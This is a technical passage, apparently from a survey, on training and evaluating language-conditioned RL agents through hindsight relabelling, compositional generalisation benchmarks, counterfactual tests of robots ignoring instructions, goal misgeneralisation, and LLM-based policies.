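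### From goal states to sentences

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) used relabelling to train agents whose goals were states of the world rather than sentences. In its simplest example, the agent sees a row of bits, flips one at each step, and has to produce a particular pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent acting at random will practically never hit the right one. But every attempt ends on some pattern, and relabelling turns the attempt into an example of how to reach that pattern. A standard learning algorithm could solve the task with up to 13 bits, and with 50 when relabelling was added.

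They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. To find a new goal, a program only had to read off where the object ended up.

Sentences are harder, because nothing in the simulator's list of coordinates spells out "pick up the blue key". Something has to describe what happened. The procedure is otherwise the same:

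1. The agent attempts instruction $c$, and the program stores every step of the trajectory in a memory called a replay buffer.
2. A describer supplies an instruction $c'$ that the trajectory satisfies.
3. The program stores a second copy of the trajectory, with $c'$ in place of $c$ and a reward at the step where the agent satisfied $c'$.
4. The learner draws steps at random from the buffer, which holds both copies, and updates the policy.

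### Why the learner has to be off-policy

The basic policy-gradient method can't use the second copy. Its equation averages over the trajectories that the current policy produces under a given instruction, and the agent reached the blue key while following a different one. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that were chosen for some other reason. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate $Q(x, a, c')$ of the average return towards

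$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a', c')$$

where $x'$ is what the agent observed next. This target depends on what followed the action, and a step forward has the same effect whatever the agent was trying to do.

Policy-gradient methods can instead correct for relabelling by multiplying each update by the product of the ratios $\pi(a \mid x, c')/\pi(a \mid x, c)$ for the current step and every earlier one. These products shrink or explode over long attempts. A ratio of 0.94 at each of 100 steps gives a product of about 0.002. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median product of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ in its robot data. Its method keeps only the current step's ratio, which makes the update slightly wrong but usable.

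### The bias of relabelled data

Easy and accidental outcomes dominate relabelled data. An untrained agent in a room of ten objects mostly picks up whatever is nearby, so most of the new examples show how to do that. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes this as useful because the new goals form a curriculum, starting with things a random policy can do and moving closer to the intended goals as the agent improves. But too much relabelled data crowds out the intended goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results with four or eight relabelled goals for every original one, and performance fell beyond eight.

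Relabelling also makes risky actions look safer than they are. Suppose a shortcut to a door has a 75% chance of stopping the robot for good. In 100 attempts, the robot reaches the door 25 times. If the program stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with its outcome as the goal, the buffer holds 125 copies labelled "reach the door". Fifty of them are successes, so the shortcut seems to work 40% of the time instead of 25%. Attempts at other goals make this worse, because they get the label "reach the door" only when the robot happens to reach the door.

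Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias and say the resulting agents tend to "run red lights". In a small test world with a 75% risk like the one above, relabelling led the agent to take the dangerous path and succeed less often than an agent trained without it. To correct for the bias, they estimate how likely each outcome was to become a label and reweight the data accordingly.

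The bias arises only when outcomes depend partly on chance. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that hindsight experience replay is unbiased when actions have predictable effects and every goal is reachable from every starting point. They also constructed environments where it fails, in which one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. The agent learns to use this action for every goal, because each jump looks in hindsight like a good way to reach wherever it landed.

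Actions in BabyAI have predictable effects, but the agent can't see the whole maze, so the location of a hidden key is effectively random to it. If the agent guesses left and finds the blue key, the attempt becomes an example of "go to the blue key", but if it finds a box instead, the new label mentions the box. Relabelling could therefore make guessing look more reliable than it is.

### Where the descriptions come from

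The simplest describer is a scripted teacher, a program that reads the simulator's internal state. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used one in rooms built in the game Doom. When the agent had to visit two objects in one episode, it succeeded 97% of the time with relabelling and about 12% without it. With relabelling, but with an unrelated code in place of the words of each instruction, like the bare numbers in Xie and colleagues' grid, it succeeded only 24% of the time. In a single-object task, giving descriptions only during the first 1% of training worked almost as well as giving them throughout.

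Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also used a scripted describer. Their agent, which pushed objects around a table, learned little without relabelling. Paraphrasing 600 instructions into more than 10,000 improved its performance, though this added no new tasks.

A scripted teacher, like a verifier, has to be programmed. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaces the teacher with a network that learns from the agent's successes. When the agent earns a reward, its instruction must correctly describe what it did. The network trains on pairs of final states and instructions from these successes, then writes new instructions for the failed attempts.

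They tested this in MiniGrid, the simulator behind BabyAI, in a single room with ten objects. Each object had a type, colour, size and shade, so the agent might be told to pick up "a tiny light blue ball". Training used 240 of the 300 possible objects. The agent saw the usual seven-by-seven view, and each attempt lasted up to 40 steps or until it picked up a wrong object. Relabelling began after 1,000 successes, when the describer got about one instruction in five completely right.

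Without relabelling, the agent succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With a perfect scripted describer it quickly reached 40%, and with the learned describer it did nearly as well. The learned describer's accuracy rose to 78% because the agent, as it improved, produced more successes to train it on. Excluding attempts that ran out of time, relabelled failures fell from 40% of the replay buffer when relabelling began to 15% by the end, while genuine successes rose from 10% to 60%.

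An agent can also generate goals that nobody has mentioned. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent called IMAGINE. A scripted partner describes what the agent has done. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", the agent infers that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". A learned reward model then predicts which known or invented goals the agent's past attempts satisfied. Fewer than half of the invented goals were achievable ("grow red lamp" was not), but success on goals the partner never described rose from 51% to 76%.

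### Descriptions from a language model

A pretrained language model can describe attempts before the agent has had any success. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Craftax, with all the game's own rewards removed from training. At each step, the simulator generated a sentence describing what the agent was facing, what was nearby, its inventory and its health. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, was given the whole record and generated several instructions the agent might have been following.

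These instructions also became the agent's next tasks. A ten-slot list held the current tasks, with priority for those the agent sometimes completed but had not yet mastered. The agent earned a reward when the cosine similarity between the description of a step and the instruction exceeded 0.9. A lower threshold sped up early learning but rewarded half-finished tasks.

After ten million steps, Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on the game's 22 standard achievements, this time using the game's own record of success. Its average success rate was 33.1%. It completed about ten achievements at least some of the time, while each of the other agents completed fewer than four. The table gives its success rates on three achievements that the others never learned.

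| Achievement | Success with relabelling |
|---|---|
| Place a table | 95.8% |
| Defeat a zombie | 87.8% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 76.6% |

One of the losing agents had trained on the game's true rewards. Zhang and colleagues had expected it to give an approximate upper limit on performance, but it probably earned those rewards too rarely to learn much. It did do better than the relabelling agent on "wake up", succeeding 90.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the ten-slot list, since the relabelling agent can forget tasks that rarely appear on it. They also added instructions from hand-written rules because the language model made mistakes, so those rules may explain some of the improvement.

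### Attempts that fit many descriptions

If the blue key is the only key in the room and starts straight ahead of the agent, picking it up satisfies eight "pick up" instructions in Baby Language. Each instruction can use "the" or "a", include or omit the colour, and include or omit "in front of you". Baby Language also has eight matching "go to" instructions.

The labels affect what the agent learns. If the describer never mentions colour, the relabelled data can't teach the agent what "blue" means. Chan and colleagues used several teachers, each describing the same outcome differently. But using every possible label isn't necessarily better. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a few carefully chosen tasks per trajectory worked better than many random ones.

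If attempts are relabelled only with instructions they satisfied, the agent can learn that any action succeeds, whatever the instruction. Chan and colleagues found that the agent also needed false descriptions of its attempts, paired with a negative reward.

Some instructions are hard to recover from a single attempt. If an agent picks up the red ball, nothing in the final state suggests "pick up the red ball or the blue key". Cideron and colleagues acknowledge that their describer can't produce "or" or "do not". The describer also works from a single state, like AGILE's reward model, so it misses the order of events. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) addresses this by describing the agent's whole route.

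### Wrong descriptions

Cideron and colleagues tested how accurate the descriptions need to be by adding errors to perfect ones. They gave each of the four attributes a fixed chance of being replaced with a wrong value. At a 50% chance, about one instruction in sixteen was completely correct, yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect descriptions. Even when each attribute had an 80% chance of being wrong, relabelling was better than not relabelling. Errors mattered less in this task because fewer than two attributes were usually enough to identify the right object.

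The errors were also random. Systematic errors, such as always calling purple objects blue, would do more harm, as with reward models. The agent in *HIGhER* also received true rewards for its original instructions, which could correct some mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' agent had no such check during training.

Vision-language models also tend to supply an instruction even when a robot has only moved by accident. Xu and colleagues give the model a list of the objects in the scene and let it answer that nothing meaningful happened. A separate query then checks whether the robot carried out the proposed instruction, and an answer of "unsure" earns half the reward. Removing any of these options made relabelling less useful.

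Checking new labels with a second model also helps. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) relabelled failed attempts at web and tool-use tasks and kept a new label only if two different language models accepted it. This check, together with discarding attempts that contained serious reasoning errors, reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%.

### Instructions that no attempt comes near

Relabelling doesn't make an agent explore. If the red door is locked and the agent has never picked up a key, its attempts might become examples of "go to the ball", but none will show how to open a locked door. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that when random exploration can't reach a distant goal, an agent may keep learning only from failures. The problem is worse for *HIGhER*, because its describer can't start learning until the agent has had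 some successes.

Relabelling can still help if the failures contain parts of the task. Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to close a microwave, starting from a policy that never succeeded. Their base algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same instruction, so it learns nothing when all of them fail, and success stayed at zero. Relabelling turned failed attempts into examples of instructions such as "Pull the microwave door open", and success on the original task reached 60%. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that the robot reused what it had learned about the microwave and its door.

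On a real robot arm, relabelling raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the base algorithm. Since the base algorithm also improved, the arm must have been able to complete the task by chance. The microwave robot also had an advantage, because it began with a policy trained on demonstrations of other household tasks. An untrained agent facing a locked door has fewer useful behaviours to recombine, and would first have to pick up the key by accident.

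## Testing whether an agent has understood the words

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues noted that an agent can solve BabyAI's GoToObj level without understanding language, because the room contains only one object. In GoToLocal the room contains other objects too, so an agent that ignores its instruction will often go to the wrong one. A success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with that of an agent that ignores its instructions.

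Even a perfect score on GoToLocal doesn't prove that an agent has understood the individual words, because it may treat "red ball" as one long word, unrelated to "red key" or "blue ball". With six colours and a few types of object, it could learn every phrase separately, but it couldn't cover the whole of Baby Language that way.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to follow instructions that combine familiar words in new ways. An agent that has practised with red keys and blue balls should be able to go to a red ball the first time someone asks.

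### What to hold back from training

Researchers test generalisation by keeping some kinds of mission out of the training data.

| What is new in the test | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of words | "red key", "blue ball" | "red ball" |
| Length | one or two clauses | four clauses |
| Wording | "pick up the ball", "grab the key" | "grab the ball" |
| Layout | some mazes | other mazes |

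The usual BabyAI test changes only the layout. Tests with new combinations of familiar words are more informative, provided that the new instruction has no equivalent in the training set and the agent has seen each word in enough different settings to work out what it refers to. The test with AGILE's held-out instructions did not meet the first condition.

When a test uses new wording, an agent trained from scratch can't know the meaning of a word that never appeared in its training, so failing to follow that word isn't a failure of generalisation. A fair test of "grab" in new sentences requires that the agent has already practised with the word in other sentences. An agent with a pretrained language model may already have learned the word from text.

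### How the training environment affects generalisation

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated three-dimensional room. The agents had a first-person view and a standard network with no special mechanism for combining words. They learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, they succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, agents practised lifting every object but putting only some of them on a bed or a tray. When told to do the same with the remaining objects, they put them in the right place over 90% of the time.

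The word "not" was more difficult. The agents learned to follow instructions like "find a box" for every object, but instructions like "find something that is not a box" for only some objects. Hill and colleagues then tested "not" with the remaining objects. Each room contained two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Objects used with "not" in training | Success in training | Success with new objects |
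|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six objects, the agents did worse than guessing. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned "not a box" as a list of the other five objects instead of as everything except a box. An agent that has to learn a hundred such lists may do better by learning a general rule. Training success fell as the number of objects grew, so an agent can score well in training and still generalise poorly.

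The agent's viewpoint mattered too. Hill and colleagues built a flat grid version of the putting task, in which the agent saw the whole grid from above. After training on putting with three of the ten objects, it succeeded 40% of the time with the other seven. When it instead saw a smaller square centred on itself, this rose to 60%, close to the 63% achieved in the three-dimensional room. Control experiments showed that the smaller field of view didn't explain the improvement. The centred view probably helped because the agent always appeared at the same place in it, so an object two squares ahead always looked the same. BabyAI's agent has this kind of view.

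Moving around also helped agents generalise. Hill and colleagues trained one network to classify whether the object named in an instruction was on the left or right of a still picture, and an almost identical network to walk to the object. On new combinations of colour and shape, the classifier got 80% right and the walking agent 100%. The walking agent saw each object from many distances and angles, which gave it more varied examples.

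These comparisons used only five copies of each agent, and lifting is much the same for every object in this simulator. Still, they show that the training environment, as well as the network, may cause a failure to generalise.

### gSCAN

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stricter set of tests called gSCAN. A model receives a six-by-six grid of coloured shapes and an instruction such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously". It must output the whole sequence of actions at once, and a single wrong action counts as failure. The models learn by imitating over 300,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning.

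Each test set contains one kind of example that was held back from training. In one, the model has to identify a circle of size 2 as "the small circle", although "small" never referred to a circle of that size in training. In another, it has to push a square that it has only pulled before, and infer that the square is heavy and needs two pushes per step. The table compares the original network with two later ones.

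| What is new in the test | 2020 network | 2021 Transformer | DemoGen (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the layout | 97.7% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| A red square as the target | 23.5% | 99.3% | 98% |
| "Small" for a circle of size 2 | 35.0% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Pushing a heavy square | 92.5% | 99.98% | 99% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 3% |
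| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% | 80% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, solved four of the seven harder tests with a general-purpose Transformer. This weakened what had looked in 2020 like strong evidence that neural networks couldn't combine words systematically. The Transformer's main advantage was attention in both directions, so that the representation of each word depended on the grid and that of each square depended on the words. Without this two-way attention, success with red squares fell from 99% to 32%.

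The same design did worse on another test. When Qiu and colleagues added instructions about objects south-west of other objects, a relation missing from training, the Transformer got 50% right with the exchange and 87% without it. An improvement on one kind of generalisation therefore may not carry over to another.

The three remaining failures have less to do with understanding words than they appear to. The south-west test uses familiar instructions, such as "walk to a blue square", but reaching the target requires a new sequence of turns. The Transformer reached the correct row or column nearly 80% of the time but never both. In the spinning test, it ended up at the right object 88% of the time but got the actions wrong along the way. An agent that looks again after every step, as BabyAI's does, might avoid some of these errors because it doesn't have to plan the whole sequence from the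 first view. Ruis and colleagues thought reinforcement learning might help with longer sequences but probably not with identifying the target.

The original network did poorly on sequences longer than those it was trained on. After training on sequences of up to 15 actions, it got 95% of new sequences within that range right, but only 19% of those with 16 actions, under 2% of those with 17, and under 1% of longer ones.

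Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, improved results on spinning instructions with a method called DemoGen. Given "pull the red square while spinning", one network generates related instructions for the same grid, such as pushing the square while spinning or pulling it hesitantly. A second network solves these, and a third uses the solutions as examples to solve the original instruction. They also used a language model to paraphrase the instructions, which increased the vocabulary from 18 words to 859. With the paraphrased instructions, DemoGen's spinning score fell from 80% to 59%, while a plain Transformer scored 19%.

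In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used GPT-3 to translate each gSCAN instruction into logical facts, then worked out the actions with a logic program whose rules were written by hand. The system got every example right in a sample from each test set. This supports Geffner's case for formal languages, but people had written the rule that defines "while spinning".

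The successful networks also needed a lot of data to learn a language of 18 words. Qiu and colleagues found that performance on most tests dropped sharply with fewer than around 144,000 demonstrations, about 40% of the 360,000 training examples.

### Building composition into the agent

A designer can give a network parts that are guaranteed to combine, rather than relying on it to learn how to combine words. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) does this in BabyAI with an agent called CERLLA. Its instructions describe an object to pick up and may include "or" and "not", as in "pick up a red object that is not a ball".

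CERLLA starts with nine value functions, one for each of six colours and three types of object. An ordinary value function estimates the return from an action. These also take an object as input, and estimate the return from heading for that particular object. The agent gets 2 for picking up a correct object and loses 0.1 per step. Suppose every object is five steps away. Picking up a correct one is then worth 1.5 and picking up a wrong one −0.5. The agent can combine the estimates for "red" and "ball" with simple arithmetic:

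| Object | Red | Ball | Red and ball (lower value) | Red or ball (higher value) | Not a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| red key | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| blue ball | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| blue key | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent computes "not a ball" by subtracting the value for "ball" from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values, so 1.5 becomes −0.5 and −0.5 becomes 1.5. It then heads for the object with the highest combined value, which for "red and not a ball" is the red key. The agent needs no further training for any such combination.

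The agent still has to learn which function goes with which word. Cohen and colleagues labelled the functions only "Symbol 0" to "Symbol 8". Given an instruction, GPT-4 proposes ten logical expressions of these symbols, and the agent tries each one in 100 episodes. If an expression succeeds at least 92% of the time, the system stores it with the instruction as an example for later prompts. For "pick up a box", ten guesses are enough to try all nine symbols. With examples that link some words to symbols, GPT-4 can make better guesses about longer instructions.

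On 162 tasks, CERLLA reached 92% success, the most its value functions allowed, after 600,000 steps of learning the language. A network based on the original BabyAI agent reached about 80% after 21 million steps. CERLLA's value functions took 19 million steps to train, so most of the saving in steps came in the language-learning stage that followed. When the agents trained on half the tasks, CERLLA did about equally well on both halves, while the BabyAI-based network did clearly worse on the half it hadn't practised.

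The comparison shows how useful the right parts can be, but the designers chose those parts. They decided that colours and types were the properties that mattered, and the value functions already distinguished red objects from blue ones. CERLLA also relies on a capable language model, and it did no better than the ordinary network when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4.

*From Trajectories to Instructions* uses the instruction in another way, by letting it change the policy's own parameters. The method, LA-MAML, builds on meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to the next. The standard version, MAML, adapts by making some attempts at the new task and updating its parameters $\theta$. LA-MAML calculates the change from the instruction alone:

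$$\theta' = \theta + \delta f_\phi(c)$$

Here $c$ is the instruction, $f_\phi$ is a learned function that turns it into parameter changes, and $\delta$ sets their size. A pretrained sentence encoder produces the representation of $c$. The table shows the average number of steps on new tasks, counting failed attempts, so lower is better.

| Environment | LA-MAML | MAML | Instruction as an ordinary input |
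|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 44 | 44 | 73 |
| PickupDist | 194 | 287 | 358 |
| OpenDoor | 204 | 561 | 463 |
| OpenDoorsOrder | 318 | 554 | 569 |

LA-MAML did much better at opening doors but no better than MAML at GoToLocal. Average steps also don't separate success from speed, since an agent can lower them by succeeding more often or by moving faster.

Removing the language-based change after training raised the average number of steps on OpenDoor from 194 to 451 in a separate run. This suggests that the instruction matters, but the agent had never trained without that change, so removing it might have harmed the policy in other ways. Giving the agent a different valid instruction would be a better check.

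### Same scene, different instruction

A counterfactual test does exactly that. The tester keeps the starting scene $s_0$ the same and replaces a trained instruction $c$ with a new one, $c'$, that is also possible in that scene. Two probabilities then matter:

$$P(\tau\in\mathrm{Sat}(c')\mid c',s_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\tau\in\mathrm{Sat}(c)\mid c',s_0)$$

The left value is how often the agent follows its instruction, and the right value is how often it does the trained task instead. An agent that ignores its instruction behaves the same way whichever instruction it gets.

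This test has exposed a serious problem in robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These models start from a network pretrained on images and text, and learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They are commonly tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. According to *LangForce* (2026), current models have largely saturated this benchmark, with success rates above 95%, and its training and test scenes are very similar.

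Fang, Feng and colleagues (*When Vision Overrides Language*, 2026) tested three such models on LIBERO without the instructions. They then built LIBERO-CF, which assigns 50 new tasks to LIBERO's scenes.

| Model | LIBERO, with instruction | LIBERO, no instruction | LIBERO-CF, new task done | LIBERO-CF, trained task done instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
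| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed over two thirds of LIBERO's tasks without instructions. In most of the benchmark, the scene is enough to identify the task. The exception is a group of ten tasks that share the same objects in the same arrangement, as *DIVA* (2026) explains. A robot that always performed the same one of these tasks would succeed 10% of the time. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.0% on this group and π0.5 scored 10.2%.

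Lack of skill could explain a low score on the new tasks, some of which involve unfamiliar objects, but not why the robots carry out the old task instead. Fang and colleagues also removed the trained task's object from some scenes and left the new instructions unchanged. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from the right one.

They propose a partial remedy that needs no new demonstrations. The robot computes one action with the instruction, $a_c$, and another without it, $a_\varnothing$, then exaggerates the difference:

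$$a = a_\varnothing + \omega\,(a_c - a_\varnothing)$$

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 8 cm with one. Setting $\omega$ to 3 triples that 2 cm difference, so the gripper moves 4 cm. This method raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained network supplied the action without language. The method can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has.

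Other benchmarks show the same weakness. *LangGap* (2026) has 59 tasks that change the object, the destination, the spatial description or the action within a fixed scene, and π0.5 completed 24.5% of them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, built RoboTwin-IF, in which pairs of instructions share the same first image. They gave three models demonstrations for only one instruction in each pair. The models succeeded at least 79% of the time on that instruction but less than 10% on the other.

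### Information that doesn't control behaviour

A robot that takes the wrong cup may still have information about the right one in its network. Researchers look for this information with a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the network's activations to predict, for example, the instructed object. If the predictions are accurate, the information is decodable. Earlier work found that the instructed object could be decodable even when the robot ignored it, which suggested that the information didn't influence the robot's actions.

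Ji and colleagues offered a different explanation in November 2026. They studied world action models, which predict future video as well as the robot's movements. Suppose a scene has a red cup and a green cup, and the robot always takes the green one. They describe the activations at each cup as a sum of parts:

| Instruction | At the red cup | At the green cup |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the red cup" | $v_r + I$ | $v_g + P + I_0$ |
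| "Take the green cup" | $v_r + I_0$ | $v_g + P + I$ |

The terms $v_r$ and $v_g$ represent the cups' appearance, $I$ marks the object named in the instruction, $P$ marks the object the robot took in training, and $I_0$ is zero. When the instruction names the red cup, $I$ marks the red cup and $P$ marks the green one. The robot takes the green cup because $P$ is stronger.

The researchers can isolate $I$ by subtracting the green cup's activations from the red cup's under each instruction, then subtracting one result from the other, which leaves only $2I$. In one layer of the OpenWAM model, $I$ had a length of 3.4, while the part that stayed the same under both instructions had a length of 26.1.

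To test whether $I$ affects behaviour, the researchers added 32 times its value at the instructed object. OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving the component associated with $P$ to the instructed object raised success to 50.8%. The rest of the network can therefore act on these signals, but this is weaker evidence that $I$ influences behaviour at its normal strength, because the changes were very large. The researchers also had to specify where the instructed object was in the image, which is part of what the robot is supposed to work out.

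Their remedy is an extra training loss called linear-decodability supervision. Small linear probes at three layers predict which parts of the image belong to the instructed object. The loss updates the network as well as the probes, so that this prediction becomes easier. The training data pair recorded images with alternative instructions and an outline of the correct object, but include no demonstrations of the alternative tasks. The researchers discard the probes after training. The table gives success rates before and after this training.

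| Model | LIBERO-CF | LangGap | RoboTwin-IF | Original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 37.5% → 71.4% | 9.0% → 47.4% | 96.0% → 96.8% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 19.9% → 60.7% | 7.6% → 54.4% | 94.0% → 89.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 16.3% → 21.5% | 9.6% → 24.0% | 89.0% → 88.2% |

In the OpenWAM layer described above, the length of $I$ rose from 3.4 to 14.1 while its direction hardly changed. This is consistent with training having strengthened a signal that was already there.

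The headline figures are somewhat inflated because the added labels covered many of the test scenes. On LIBERO-CF scenes with no such labels, InternW0-Δ succeeded 67.7% of the time, OpenWAM 49.6% and LingBot-VA 27.4%. These are still large improvements. In a small test on a real robot, all the demonstrations showed it pressing a red button. OpenWAM and LingBot-VA failed all ten trials when told to press a green or blue button, and InternW0-Δ succeeded in four. After the extra training, all three succeeded every time.

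An agent can identify the right object or destination and still fail the task. On RoboTwin-IF tasks that changed where an object should go, LingBot-VA reached the right destination slightly more often after the extra training, but completed slightly fewer tasks. It had become worse at grasping, with valid grasps falling from 95.2% of attempts to 64.4%.

### Which goal did the agent learn?

The robots in these tests learned from demonstrations, but training with reward leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose that in every training maze the red object is also the one nearest the agent. Going to the red object and going to the nearest object then earn the same reward. The verifier is correct and the agent may score 100%, but its training does not determine which goal it will pursue when another object is nearer than the red one.

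Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

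Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, emphasise that this can happen even when the designer has specified the reward correctly. In one of their examples, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When it is paired with a partner that visits them in the wrong order, the agent keeps following and collects penalties. This differs from the drawer problem in the section on reward models, where the learned reward itself favoured some wrong outcomes.

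Instructions are supposed to prevent this kind of mistake by stating the goal, but they can only do so if the agent has learned to use them. In the earlier example where 90% of the instructions said "red", the goal of always pressing red fitted most of the training data. The robots that repeat their trained tasks have a similar habit for each scene. Since they often complete the old task, the failure looks more like a wrong goal than a loss of skill.

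A counterfactual test can reveal that an agent has learned an unintended goal only if that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior in the test. Changing "red ball" to "blue ball" wouldn't expose an agent that goes to the nearest object if the blue ball were nearest. Testers therefore need to vary the scene as well as the words, and they may not think of every habit that fits the training data.

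### Would more varied training data solve the problem?

One could object that all these failures come from narrow training data, and that ignoring the words would no longer work if every scene came with many instructions. There is good evidence for this. Hill and colleagues' agents handled "not" much better after training with more objects, and Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Ji and colleagues trained OpenWAM on demonstrations of different tasks in identical starting scenes, its success rate in new RoboTwin-IF scenes rose from 11% to 48%.

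But more data isn't enough if the scene still predicts the task. The models Fang and colleagues tested had been pretrained on large collections of images and text, but still learned to ignore instructions in scenes where the words added little. BabyAI avoids this in most levels by choosing the instruction at random, so the agent can't tell from the view alone which object to go to.

This is easy in a simulator but laborious with real robots, because someone has to recreate each scene and demonstrate another task in it. That may be impossible for recordings that other people made years ago. *CAST* (2025) tries to avoid this by generating new instructions for recorded scenes, along with actions that branch off from the original recording. Linear-decodability supervision needs only the new instructions and the outlines of the objects, but it doesn't teach the robot new movements.

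More varied data will probably remove much of the tendency to ignore instructions, but it is less certain to produce correct behaviour for every new combination. OpenWAM still failed more than half the time after training on contrasting demonstrations, and gSCAN's models failed to pull while spinning even though they had tens of thousands of examples of pulling and of spinning. A designer also cannot vary everything that an agent might mistake for the goal.

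## Agents built on pretrained language models

A network that starts from random weights would learn "blick" as easily as "red", but a pretrained language model would learn "red" more easily because it was trained on a huge amount of text in which red is a colour, keys open doors, and people look in the next room for things they can't find. An agent controlled by such a model doesn't have to learn from reward how these words relate to one another. It still has to learn from reward how they apply to a particular world, including which commands work there, what each one changes, and how to search a maze without going in circles.

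In BabyAI, researchers usually describe the agent's view to a language model in sentences. The model takes the instruction and the description as input and outputs an action. The model is still an instruction-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid x, c)$, except that the observation $x$ is now text, like the instruction $c$. Pretraining on language doesn't guarantee that a policy will use its instruction, as the robots that repeated their trained tasks show, but it usually lets the agent succeed some of the time before any further training.

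### Scoring actions by their names

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. GLAM, an early system that Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, uses these probabilities to choose actions in BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI with written observations. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ in each action's name, then scales the results so that they add up to one:

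$$s(a)=\prod_j p(w_j \mid x, c, w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}),\qquad \pi(a\mid x,c)=\frac{s(a)}{\sum_b s(b)}$$

Suppose the model gives "turn" a probability of 0.2, and "left" a probability of 0.5 after "turn". The score of "turn left" is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the only other actions are "pick up", with a score of 0.06, and "go forward", with a score of 0.04, the agent turns left 50% of the time, picks something up 30% and goes forward 20%.

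Reward changes these probabilities through the policy gradient, as in Branavan and colleagues' work, but $\theta$ now stands for the language model's weights. If turning left was part of a successful attempt, the update makes the tokens "turn left" more probable after similar descriptions. GLAM uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. This limit matters more for a pretrained model, because a large, badly chosen update could damage abilities it learned in pretraining.

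An agent that scores a fixed list of actions can't produce an invalid command. However, someone has to supply the list, and longer action names tend to score lower because their scores are products of more token probabilities.

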